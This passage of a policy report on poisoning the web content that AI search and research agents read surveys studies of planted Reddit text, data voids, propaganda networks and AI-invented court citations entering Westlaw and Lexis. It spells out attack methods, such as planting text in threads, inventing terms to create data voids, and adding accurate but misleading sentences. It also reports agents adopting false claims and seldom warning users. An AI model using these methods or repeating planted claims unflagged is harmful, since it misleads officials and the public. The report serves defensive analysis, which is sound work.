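The paper's best-known figure, 38–51%, is the rate at which reports named the target, counted only among runs where the altered page reached the agent. Across all runs, the rate was 22–37%. The introduction describes the 38–51% figure correctly, as the results show, but the abstract presents it as the share of generated reports that cite the planted content. The abstract also gives 30–53% for an attack on an entire subreddit (a Reddit forum on one subject). That figure, too, counts only runs where altered content reached the agent,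 and it comes from the full-text test, which altered three pages.

The agents cited the altered page more readily than they named its target. Co-STORM cited the page in every exposed run, because it copies each snippet into its notes, but named the target in only half of them. OmniThink was harder to influence because it splits what it retrieves into chunks and uses only the three most similar to the section it is writing, which sometimes excludes the planted text. Results also varied by subject. An invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of exposed reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. The researchers guess that the model was less likely to accept claims about an unknown currency.

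Altering three pages instead of one raised the overall rate in the snippet test to between 33% and 46%, mostly because the agent was more likely to come across at least one altered page.

The snippet results probably overstate what an ordinary commenter could achieve. A search engine shows only some of a page's words in a snippet, and the attacker's comment may never be among them, whereas the program added the planted text every time the page came up. The full-text test avoids this problem because the agents received whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text was at most 4% of everything the agents retrieved, yet 18% to 31% of all reports named the target.

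Putting the text at the end of a thread made the simulated attack harder, since a comment that other users vote to the top is more likely to be read. Other features made the attack easier, because no moderator could delete the text and the program that wrote it had seen the questions. The researchers also picked their pages from the agents' search logs, while a real attacker would have to find the right page by running searches and watching what came up.

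### Health supplements

After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a supplements forum reported similar attempts on their own pages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov then gave Co-STORM 460 more questions, adapted from Reddit posts about compounds backed by little good evidence. The planted text promoted a compound that doesn't exist. It reached the agent in 99 runs, and 46 reports named the compound.

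The rate among exposed runs was 46.5%, close to the 50.6% in the main test. But exposure fell by about two thirds, because these questions were more varied and no single page could cover them. Applying the study to a legislature or court therefore requires an estimate of exposure for the questions its staff ask, which the study cannot provide. Its wider pool of topics included legal advice, but none of the 11 clusters it tested was legal or legislative.

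The formula also needs a correction for most policy questions, because a report can give the planted answer even if the attack failed. A figure such as 50 decibels could come from old guidance or another country's rules, whereas an invented restaurant could come only from the planted text. A fair test would run the same questions without the planted text and subtract the reports that still give 50.

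### What makes a page more likely to be cited

The 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues that introduced generative engine optimisation (GEO) found that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in an AI answer. Later work gives more weight to relevance. In *What Drives AI Citations*, the only page features reliably linked to citation were measures of how well the page matched the question. The match between the question and a page's best paragraph mattered for all three engines studied. Pages whose titles matched the question got 16.8% more citations from Gemini but no more from ChatGPT, which rewrites the question into its own searches.

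A cited page may contribute little to the answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) examined about 21,000 citations from ChatGPT, Google's AI search and Perplexity to see which pages influenced the answers most. The most influential pages were longer, divided into clear sections, and more likely to contain definitions, figures, comparisons or step-by-step instructions. They were also closer in meaning to the finished answer, which is partly circular because an answer built from a page will resemble it.

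The style of a false passage seems to matter less than its relevance to the question. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave models false passages in several styles. Passages relevant to the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while those on other subjects did little harm, with one exception. No style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third.

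For the wind turbine question, this suggests that the most effective planted text would be a plain paragraph that mentions turbines, homes and a number. An agency could compete by stating the rule in an equally plain paragraph on its own site.

### How agents handle a false page among true ones

In the Cornell Tech experiments, the planted text usually added a name to a list, and nothing contradicted it. A false statement about the law would normally appear alongside true ones that contradict it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable*, tested a situation closer to this. They wrote false documents for 100 research tasks and added them to the material available to two open-source agents, each running on three large models. Without a false document, no report endorsed the false conclusion. With one, an average of 54.7% did, not counting reports that only mentioned the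 conclusion. Adding more false documents made little difference.

Timing made more difference. When the false document was present from the start, 40.5% of reports adopted its conclusion, compared with 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report. An agent that continues its research after finding a false page apparently has a chance to correct the mistake.

The apparent source also mattered. When three false documents were attributed to prestigious institutions, agents adopted their conclusion 61% of the time if the documents looked like research papers and 37.5% of the time if they looked like social media posts. These styles had more effect than rhetoric did, possibly because they imitate kinds of publication. A forged research paper is therefore more persuasive than a comment on a popular forum, but it is harder for an attacker to get retrieved because it has to rank on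 its own.

Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that each of five models with web search had recognised as false when asked to check them. The agents could still adopt the documents' conclusions, even when running on one of those models. Models evidently recognise a falsehood more easily when asked to check it than when they encounter it in the middle of a long task.

The test also covered Gemini Deep Research, which adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. But the researchers supplied those documents as files, so the result doesn't show that the agent would have found the same text on a web page.

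More searching makes agents less vulnerable to unreliable websites, according to *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers added one such website to the end of the real results of an agent's first search, in 300 test cases that covered misinformation, hidden advertising and other harms. The attack success rate ranged from 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, when limited to one search, to 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, when allowed up to three. When GPT-4.1-mini could decide for itself when to stop, its rate stayed near 74% however many searches it was allowed. When it had to use all its searches, the rate fell to 50% with three and 37% with nine. The high rates are partly due to the researchers keeping only test cases that had already misled a small model.

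Models don't seem to search more when they find a contradiction. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built an artificial web of 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that a model could not answer from memory. They put one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although there was no limit on how many true articles it could read. It made 6.6 searches and page views per question, compared with 6.5 without the false article. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%, though the sample was small.

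Shah and Ozgur suspect that models trust the first result too much, but they tested only that position. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, false documents at the bottom of the results were almost as effective as those at the top, and Dong and colleagues put their false documents last. So an attacker probably only needs to get a page into the results, not make it rank first.

The most recent of these tests, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), rewrote the search results for 418 factual questions so that a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one. Averaged over 14 models, agents gave that wrong answer in 68% of the cases where it appeared in their results. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so about half the time. Even on questions these four had answered correctly without searching, the rate was 33% to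 40%.

This is a much harsher test than one edited page, since the agent had little or no true text to compare with the false text. It is closer to the document store in which all the retrieved passages are planted. The more worrying result for officials is that the agents rarely said anything was wrong. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result warned the user, although some models had noted a conflict in their reasoning.

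### Which policy questions are exposed

In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu (2026) report the measurement closest to legislative work. In May 2026 they asked three models with web search for the positions of 13 US and Japanese parties on subjects such as economic regulation. They sorted the citations in 3,861 answers by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish on the cited site.

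GPT-5 took 67% of its US citations and 83% of its Japanese ones from the party's own website, and almost none from sites where anyone can publish. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 13% of its US citations and 17% of its Japanese ones from such open sites. Claude Sonnet 4 relied heavily on news media and other organisations' sites. Telling the models about the user's political views made almost no difference.

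Answers about the Republican Party, which was in government, drew on the party's own website far less than answers about the other US parties drew on theirs. With GPT-5, the share was 10% for the Republicans and 87% for the others. The researchers suggest that other sites publish so much about a ruling party that its own pages get crowded out. That is plausible, but three of the four other US parties were small, so the difference may be due more to size than to being in office.

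These figures show where an attacker could publish but don't measure whether an attack would work. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that models often cite easily edited sources but reflect them poorly in their answers. Counting citations may therefore exaggerate the danger.

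Planted pages seem more likely to mislead a model when little else online covers the question. *The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Perplexity by planting pages on live websites and asking questions about them. On invented people, about whom nothing else existed online, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 100% to 40%. On everyday questions it fell only to 90%. Perplexity was easier to mislead, with accuracy dropping to 30% on invented people and 50% on everyday questions. The test had only five or ten questions per category, and some of its percentages don't correspond to a whole number of questions, so only the broad pattern is worth relying on.

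In one of their examples, Perplexity's original answer was that Americans might be able to buy a health-tracking ring with tax-free medical savings. After the researchers planted a page about an invented change in tax guidance, its answer was that the ring no longer qualified. The US tax authority publishes its own guidance but may have no page about that particular ring.

This suggests a rough way to sort policy questions by risk, although nobody has tested it on legislative staff. The safest questions are probably those that an official page answers directly, such as the current text of a statute, a member's vote or the latest unemployment rate. For these, false text would have to compete with a high-ranking source that contradicts it.

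Questions about how a programme works in practice look more exposed. "Why do people give up on applying for this benefit?" resembles the questions about cancelling Comcast, and the best evidence may well be a few forum threads. The same is probably true of questions about a little-known company bidding for a contract, the background of a witness at a hearing, or a dispute over one local wind farm. Comparisons between countries are a less obvious case. Each country publishes its own noise limit, but the only full list may be a Wikipedia table, and an agent that finds it has little reason to open thirty regulations in a dozen languages.

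An official source can also mislead an agent if it answers a slightly different question. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) found that search agents given true evidence about a similar question sometimes used its answer for the question they had been asked. Telling the agents to check each condition in the question reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Suppose the noise regulation allows 50 decibels in industrial areas and 40 near homes. Someone could add an accurate sentence about the industrial limit to a popular page on wind turbines and homes, and a moderator who checked it against the regulation would have no reason to remove it.

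## What search engine manipulation and propaganda networks show

AI systems that read the web usually find pages through a search engine, so manipulated search rankings can affect what they read. Search companies have faced this problem since the 1990s. Retailers, pranksters and governments have all found ways to push chosen pages up the results.

### Link farms and Google bombs

Google's original ranking method, PageRank, counted a link from one page to another as a recommendation, and gave more weight to links from pages that many others linked to. In its usual form, the score of a page p is:

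PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d Σ PR(u)/L(u)

Here N is the number of pages on the web and d is a constant, usually 0.85. The sum covers every page u that links to p, and L(u) is the number of links on u. A page with no incoming links scores (1 − d)/N. If someone creates 1,000 such pages that each link only to p, then p scores (1 − d)/N × (1 + 0.85 × 1,000), which is 851 times as much as each of them. A group of sites built for this purpose is called a link farm.

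Google responded by ignoring or penalising links that looked artificial, most notably with its Penguin update in 2012, but it often caught them late. In the winter of 2010–11, the retailer J.C. Penney ranked first for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding", helped by paid links on about two thousand mostly unrelated pages. Google demoted it only after The New York Times asked about the links. The penalties also did not address text added to established sites, the method that the Cornell Tech experiments simulated.

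Google bombing worked because Google treated the text of a link as a description of the page it led to. In 2003 bloggers began linking the phrase "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography, which rose to the top of the results for that phrase even though it did not contain it. Google changed its ranking in January 2007 to detect such campaigns, and the search then mostly returned articles about the prank. The prank had worked partly because hardly anyone else was trying to rank for "miserable failure", and Google's change did nothing about the lack of competition for obscure phrases in general.

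Both tricks help a page meet the retrieval condition but not the generation condition, since Bush's biography contained nothing about failure that a model could have repeated.

### Data voids

A data void is a search term for which little reliable material exists. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft, who coined the term, and the researcher danah boyd described how manipulators use such gaps. Before November 2017, for example, few people searched for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas. After a gunman killed 26 people at a church there, many people did, and activists filled the gap with false claims that the killer belonged to a left-wing group.

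An attacker needs no skill at search ranking to fill a void, because there are almost no other pages to compete with. The attacker can even create a void by inventing a term. For example, a wind farm developer could make up a name for a supposed method of averaging turbine noise, describe it on a few websites and use it in a letter to the environmental agency. An analyst who looked up the name would find only the developer's pages.

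Search engines have responded with banners warning that good results are scarce or that a story is still developing. According to *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's misinformation journal, search engines apply these warnings inconsistently, and little is known about whether chatbots that use the same results pass the warnings on. The study also proposes that search companies work with news organisations to fill data voids before manipulators do. This works only for voids that somebody has noticed, and news events and narrow questions keep creating new ones.

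### One answer in place of ten links

The best direct comparison found that planted text did less harm in chatbot answers than in search results, even though conflicts between sources are easier to see in search results. Someone who searches for a noise limit can see that one result gives 40 decibels and another gives 50, whereas an AI model has usually resolved the conflict before the reader sees its answer.

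*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories. They took 15 false stories that China, Iran or Russia had promoted since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access. The chatbots clearly debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time.

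NPR counted a chatbot as failing if its answer did not challenge the story at all, and a search engine as failing if every relevant result on the first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often, even though search engines needed only one good link to pass. The AI answers and the search results cited state-linked media at largely similar rates, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how the models weighed the sources they found.

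The short AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. After NPR sent Microsoft the failed queries, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Google objected that the questions were rare in normal use. The federal judge who looked at Gemini's answer during an ordinary Google search was reading this kind of AI summary.

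An AI answer can also contain the right warning where few people will read it. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The source was a video imitating the magazine. The warning that no government had confirmed the claim appeared only in the sixth paragraph of the answer and at the end.

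### Hot dogs, rabies and telephone numbers

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how little effort it takes to plant a claim. He spent about 20 minutes writing an article for his own website, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which ranked him first in an invented South Dakota contest. He told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the site doesn't get much traffic. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries were repeating the claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

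The test shows that the method works, but on a very easy subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed practically no searches on the topic, so a single page could dominate it. Germain's follow-up in May, *The AI at Google is being manipulated* (2026), is more relevant to government because it found manipulated answers about health and personal finance. It also reports that Google and other companies were working on a fix.

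In a Reddit hoax in June 2026, members of a group devoted to feeding false material to AI systems spread a story that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes summaries above search results, repeated it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, the answer cited a fake news article and an unrelated ABC News report, and included invented details about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reports that the tool later stopped giving the answer. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, puts the group's following at 46,000, although it dates only from January.

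Data voids can exist even for a US president, who gets more news coverage than almost anyone. News organisations don't publish articles saying that the president has not died of rabies, for example. The more specific a false claim is, the less likely it is that an existing page directly contradicts it.

The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the tool's false answer about Trump's death partly to poisoned training data. Retrieval is a more likely explanation, because the tool cited the fake article.

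Criminals use the same method to plant telephone numbers. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape described a campaign that placed false airline support numbers on hacked government and university websites, on YouTube and in Yelp reviews. Perplexity and Google's AI summaries then presented some of them as official. The victims were consumers, but the method would also work with the helpline for a benefit or a tax office, and the hacked government sites show that a page at an official address can contain text the government didn't write.

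### The paid trade

*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) counts more than 50 companies that sell generative engine optimisation (GEO) and cites a forecast that the market will grow from $1.01 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion by 2034. Such forecasts are often little more than guesses, but the industry is clearly large enough that a government could hire professionals.

Israel has done so at least twice. OECD's *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives* (2026), another AI-generated entry, puts Israel's contract with Clock Tower X at $46.5 million. The firm belongs to Brad Parscale, who managed Trump's 2020 campaign for most of its length. The contract probably pays for much more than text aimed at chatbots. According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), the team built nine websites and a mock AI platform to test whether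 the platform would draw on the sites. In those tests, the platform was most likely to pick up information based on solid sources.

The other case looks more like the research that legislative staff use. In August 2026 the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which presented itself as an American think tank, began publishing reports online. An advertising firm, Piro, had created it. Responsible Statecraft reports that Piro received $900,000 from the Israeli government through a French public relations company. According to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026), the site published 124 reports in nine days, totalling more than 560,000 words, or about 4,500 words each. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?* notes that none had a named author and that 73 appeared within two days.

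One of them, the Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), reviews tests of chatbots for bias against racial, ethnic and religious groups. A legislative aide preparing a hearing on AI bias might well want such a review. The sponsor is on public record because US law requires agents of foreign governments to file their material with the Justice Department, which received this report on 7 August. But an AI system that retrieves the report from the institute's website won't identify who paid for it unless it also checks the department's register.

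Paying for arguments is not poisoning in itself, but publishing them under a false identity misleads readers about who is speaking, even when every sentence is true. The money and the word count show only what the sponsor wanted, not how often chatbots used the material.

Russia has similar plans. Bloomberg News reviewed leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, UK and EU sanctions, that describe networks of fake Wikipedia-style reference sites. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (2026) lists search engines and chatbots among the targets. Such documents are better evidence of intentions than of results, since propaganda contractors often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

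### The Pravda network

The longest argument about real-world poisoning concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French agency Viginum exposed in February 2024. The network published about 3.6 million articles that year. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites also have few readers, and The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. This low readership led the American Sunlight Project, a research group, to suggest in early 2025 that the articles were really meant for AI systems, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

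In March 2025 NewsGuard published an audit that seemed to confirm this. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot three questions about each story: one neutral, one that assumed the story was true, and one from a user trying to produce propaganda. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33% of the 450 answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes both the figure and the explanation. It criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, relying on obscure questions, and grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, eight times each, from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

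All 34 Pravda citations came in answers to narrow questions. Five of those questions came from NewsGuard, and another five concerned details found only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Three questions about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations. The researchers conclude that chatbots use Pravda pages when they can find nothing better, and that successful grooming would have shown up in answers to all kinds of questions.

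That pattern fits a data void, but the evidence is thin. The study used only thirteen questions, which is few even with repetition, and almost all the citations came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot. It also inferred the voids from how specific the questions were and did not count the reliable pages available on each.

The two explanations are also compatible. Ridl, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, argues that the findings do not contradict each other, and a NewsGuard researcher herself described in Lawfare how disinformation exploits data voids. A network that publishes millions of pages is bound to fill some of these gaps, whether or not anyone planned each one. If an official asks about one of them, a page retrieved for lack of competition is as harmful as one retrieved through skillful manipulation. How often people ask such questions remains in dispute.

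### What the later audits measured

NewsGuard defends its loaded questions in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* by arguing that some people use chatbots to confirm what they already believe. Officials can do this too, for instance when an aide looks for evidence to support a position a legislator has already taken.

The wording of a question seems to affect which sources chatbots cite. Maristany de las Casas and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (*Talking points*, 2025) put 15 questions about Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. The answers cited sources linked to the Russian state 11% of the time for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for those demanding material to support a fixed view. Only two links in the test led to Pravda sites. The institute counted citations, and an answer can cite a source to rebut it.

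Miller's figures come from *GEO for Geopolitics*, a report he co-wrote for the think tank Demos. The report tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation that is separate from the Pravda network. Of 3,000 answers, 16.6% served the organisation's purpose and another 30.9% discussed its claims without identifying the source as sanctioned or illegitimate. About 52% rebutted the claims, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026).

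In one case, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were mining cryptocurrency at state power stations. Flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* argues that the test used leading questions and does not show that Russia designed the sites for AI. Part of the evidence of design in the report it criticizes is that 98% of the pages checked let AI companies' software copy their text. This is weak evidence because websites allow such copying by default.

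The two latest audits, from autumn 2026, seem to contradict each other. The Global Disinformation Index, in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Both models repeated the claims in about 70% of answers. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower still on ordinary questions about Ukraine.

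| Audit | Questions | Answers | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories, three wordings each | 450 | Repeated the false story | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13, mostly narrow | 416 | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15, in five languages | 300 | Cited a source linked to the Russian state | 18% |
| Miller | Claims from one Russian organisation | 3,000 | Served the organisation's purpose | 16.6% |
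| NPR | 15 false stories, two wordings each | 180 | Did not clearly debunk the story | About 25% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70–71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Agreed with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

Much of the gap comes from scoring. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it named the source and expressed doubt. When asked whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counted this reasonable answer as a repetition. The rates fall to about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral if only answers that presented a claim as true are counted.

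The rest probably comes from the choice of questions. GDI looked for voids, while Greene and Shapiro sampled propaganda and news about one of the most heavily reported wars in history. Their study gives the best estimate of what an ordinary user sees when asking about Ukraine, and its size makes it much more reliable than the earlier audits. They had each model answer every question about three times, which matters because a model's answers to the same question vary. When GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, the replies ranged from stating the capture as fact to finding no evidence for it.

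The low figure is unlikely to hold for subjects with little coverage, such as a dispute over one local wind farm. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited by NPR, found that AI tools are wrong more often when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful. Paywalls can make this worse. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, notes that many leading newspapers charge readers or block AI companies' software, while state media from Russia and China are free to copy.

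All these audits used questions about foreign policy or war, which are subjects legislatures deal with, but researchers and journalists wrote the questions. None of the audits studied a staff member doing a real task, and none of the planted claims, including the hot dog title and the Pravda stories, is known to have misled an official at work.

### From the web into training data

Most of these audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so they provide little evidence of whether the network's text has changed the models themselves. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, searched for that text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

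Even 40,000 is tiny compared with the roughly 2 billion items in each monthly release of the archive. DFRLab still expects the Pravda articles to affect models' answers about Russian foreign policy, where other text is scarcer. This is plausible, but the lab could not test it because the training data for the large open model it used ended in December 2023, before most of the articles were published.

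Its tests on older propaganda had mixed results. When given the opening of an article about biological laboratories in Ukraine by the Russian state broadcaster RT, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. Yet the model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, possibly because the developer, Meta, had filtered those pages out. Some developers now exclude the Pravda network by name. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) did so for a model built to serve European languages more equally.

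Answers that depend on retrieval are easier to correct, because one good new page can be enough. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial in which it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing the charity's own articles, while others kept repeating the error. An agency that finds a false noise limit online could likewise state the correct limit on its own page and say there that the false figure is wrong.

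## How false authorities enter legal databases and official records

An outsider would usually have to mislead a court first to get false text into Westlaw or Lexis. That is difficult because each side's lawyers have a reason to check the other side's authorities. But courts sometimes repeat false text in their judgments, and the publishers' job is to reproduce what a court wrote.

### From the court to the database

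When a court issues an opinion, its clerk or judge usually sends the text to the publishers. In 2013 Lexis received new cases every 15 minutes and put them online in searchable form within hours, according to LexisNexis' *Case Law & Shepard's Editorial Process* (2013). Editors then corrected formatting and citations, and asked the court to approve any substantive change. Staff lawyers read each case to see how it treated earlier ones and recorded the results in Shepard's, a service people use to check whether a case is still good law. Other staff wrote a summary of the case and headnotes, which are short statements of its points of law.

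Westlaw processes cases in much the same order. Hall's *The Westlaw editorial process for case law* lists loading, an entry in KeyCite (Westlaw's equivalent of Shepard's), headnotes, subject classification and links. According to Legal Current, a Thomson Reuters blog, the Supreme Court's 2012 ruling on the Affordable Care Act was on Westlaw in under a minute, but the editorial work took until the evening. The company had spent months preparing for that case. These accounts are more than a decade old, and software probably does more of the work now.

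Both systems put the text online before the editors have finished editing it. An invented case should stand out when they check the citations, because its citation leads to no case or to a different one. A false statement about a real authority is harder to notice. If a tribunal wrote that the wind turbine regulation allows 50 decibels near homes, an editor would have to open the regulation to see the mistake.

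Someone could also try to submit a forged judgment. Thomson Reuters' *Submission guidelines for court opinions* invite lawyers as well as courts to email decisions for inclusion on Westlaw. The guidelines do not explain how the company authenticates these decisions, though it could compare them with the court's own records. Under the *Opinion Formatting & Privacy Guidelines* of the New York Law Reporting Bureau, the state's official publisher, anyone may suggest an opinion, but the bureau takes the text from the court system's database or asks the judge for it. A forged attachment should therefore never be published.

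Judges' offices email their opinions to the bureau as Word or WordPerfect files. Staff must copy the judge on the email, so the judge would see a forgery unless the forger copied a lookalike address instead. The bureau cannot process digitally signed files and asks staff to remove the signatures, which discards one way of proving who issued the text. It usually posts opinions within hours and sends them to Westlaw, and other websites republish them.

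Comparing a database with the court's website won't always expose tampering, because differences between the two can be normal. In some US jurisdictions, the final text of an opinion is the publisher's edited version, while many courts' websites offer only the first release (Justia, 2014).

### The invented Varghese case

The best-documented case of false text entering the two databases came from Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Mata said a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight, and his lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find the cases. When the court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, they filed the invented text.

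One of the invented cases was Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, supposedly a decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) called its legal analysis "gibberish". The fake decision starts with a claim over one man's death, which turns into another man's claim that an airline refused to let him board. Its docket number and its place in the printed law reports belonged to two other cases, and several of the decisions it cites don't exist either. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that the court had never issued it.

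On 22 June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm, and attached a copy of the fake case, Varghese, to his opinion as an appendix. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), written by a law librarian who was watching Westlaw and Lexis that night, reports that both databases included the appendix's full text and turned its citations into links, even though it was watermarked with a warning not to cite it as legal authority. Within a few days both companies had replaced the text with a picture of the fake case and added disclaimers.

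A reader can still examine the picture, but an ordinary word search or a retrieval system that indexes only text won't find the text in it. Software that reads text from images could recover it.

While the text was in the databases, it was a bigger hazard for a retrieval system than for a human reader. Someone who opens Castel's opinion learns on the first page that the cases are fake. A retrieval system could index a paragraph from the appendix without that page or the watermark, and the paragraph would read like an appeals court's reasoning. The text probably didn't affect any AI tool at the time, because Westlaw and Lexis didn't release their AI research assistants widely until later that year.

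When the lawyers' own counsel responded to the threat of sanctions, the first version of the brief also included three of the fake cases in its table of authorities. Counsel noticed and corrected the mistake, which Castel called innocent.

By June 2026, other courts had cited Mata v. Avianca 289 times by Shepard's count and 265 times by KeyCite's. According to UNC Law Library, only one other court, the Fifth Circuit, had cited Varghese. It named Varghese as an example of a nonexistent case in February 2026, while sanctioning another lawyer. No court appears to have relied on Varghese as law.

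### Warning labels

Courts now write about invented citations so often that Westlaw and Lexis both have procedures for handling them. A day or two after receiving such a decision, Westlaw adds an editor's note about "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools" and makes clear that they are not the court's own. In June 2026, Lexis was introducing a notice about "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", marked with a red exclamation mark in a pink triangle. The citations stay in the text because they are part of the record, but neither company plans to link them to anything.

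Both have sometimes failed at this and linked an invented case to the real one printed at the cited place in the law reports, so a reader who clicked would find a decision about something else. Lexis's new system is meant to prevent such links. The company also plans to let users jump to the first suspect citation and see what is wrong with it.

The UNC Law Library compared the number of labelled decisions with the number in a database that Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps of court decisions about AI-invented material.

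| Source, early June 2026 | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin (US decisions) | About 720 | About 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis, with warning | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw, with warning | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The federal figures are close, but Westlaw had labelled fewer than half as many state decisions as Charlotin had found. The companies did not necessarily miss the rest, because they may not carry every state trial court order and the three counts are based on different criteria.

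The labels mostly cover fakes that a court has already exposed. They also appear at the top of the page, so an AI tool that retrieves passages needs to attach the warning to every passage from the decision. It is unclear whether the companies' own tools do this.

### False citations in judges' own reasons

An invented case does more damage when the judge relies on it, because the decision then carries no warning and later courts may follow it. This can happen when a judge signs an order drafted by one of the parties, a common practice in many US trial courts. In Shahid v. Esaam (2025), Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, because it relied on two cases that did not exist.

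Judges and their staff can also introduce the error. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley criticized two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. In letters to Grassley, Julien Neals of New Jersey blamed an intern's use of ChatGPT, and Henry Wingate of Mississippi blamed a law clerk's use of Perplexity. Charlotin's database also includes a January 2026 case from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India. The entry lists the judge as the AI user and records four invented cases.

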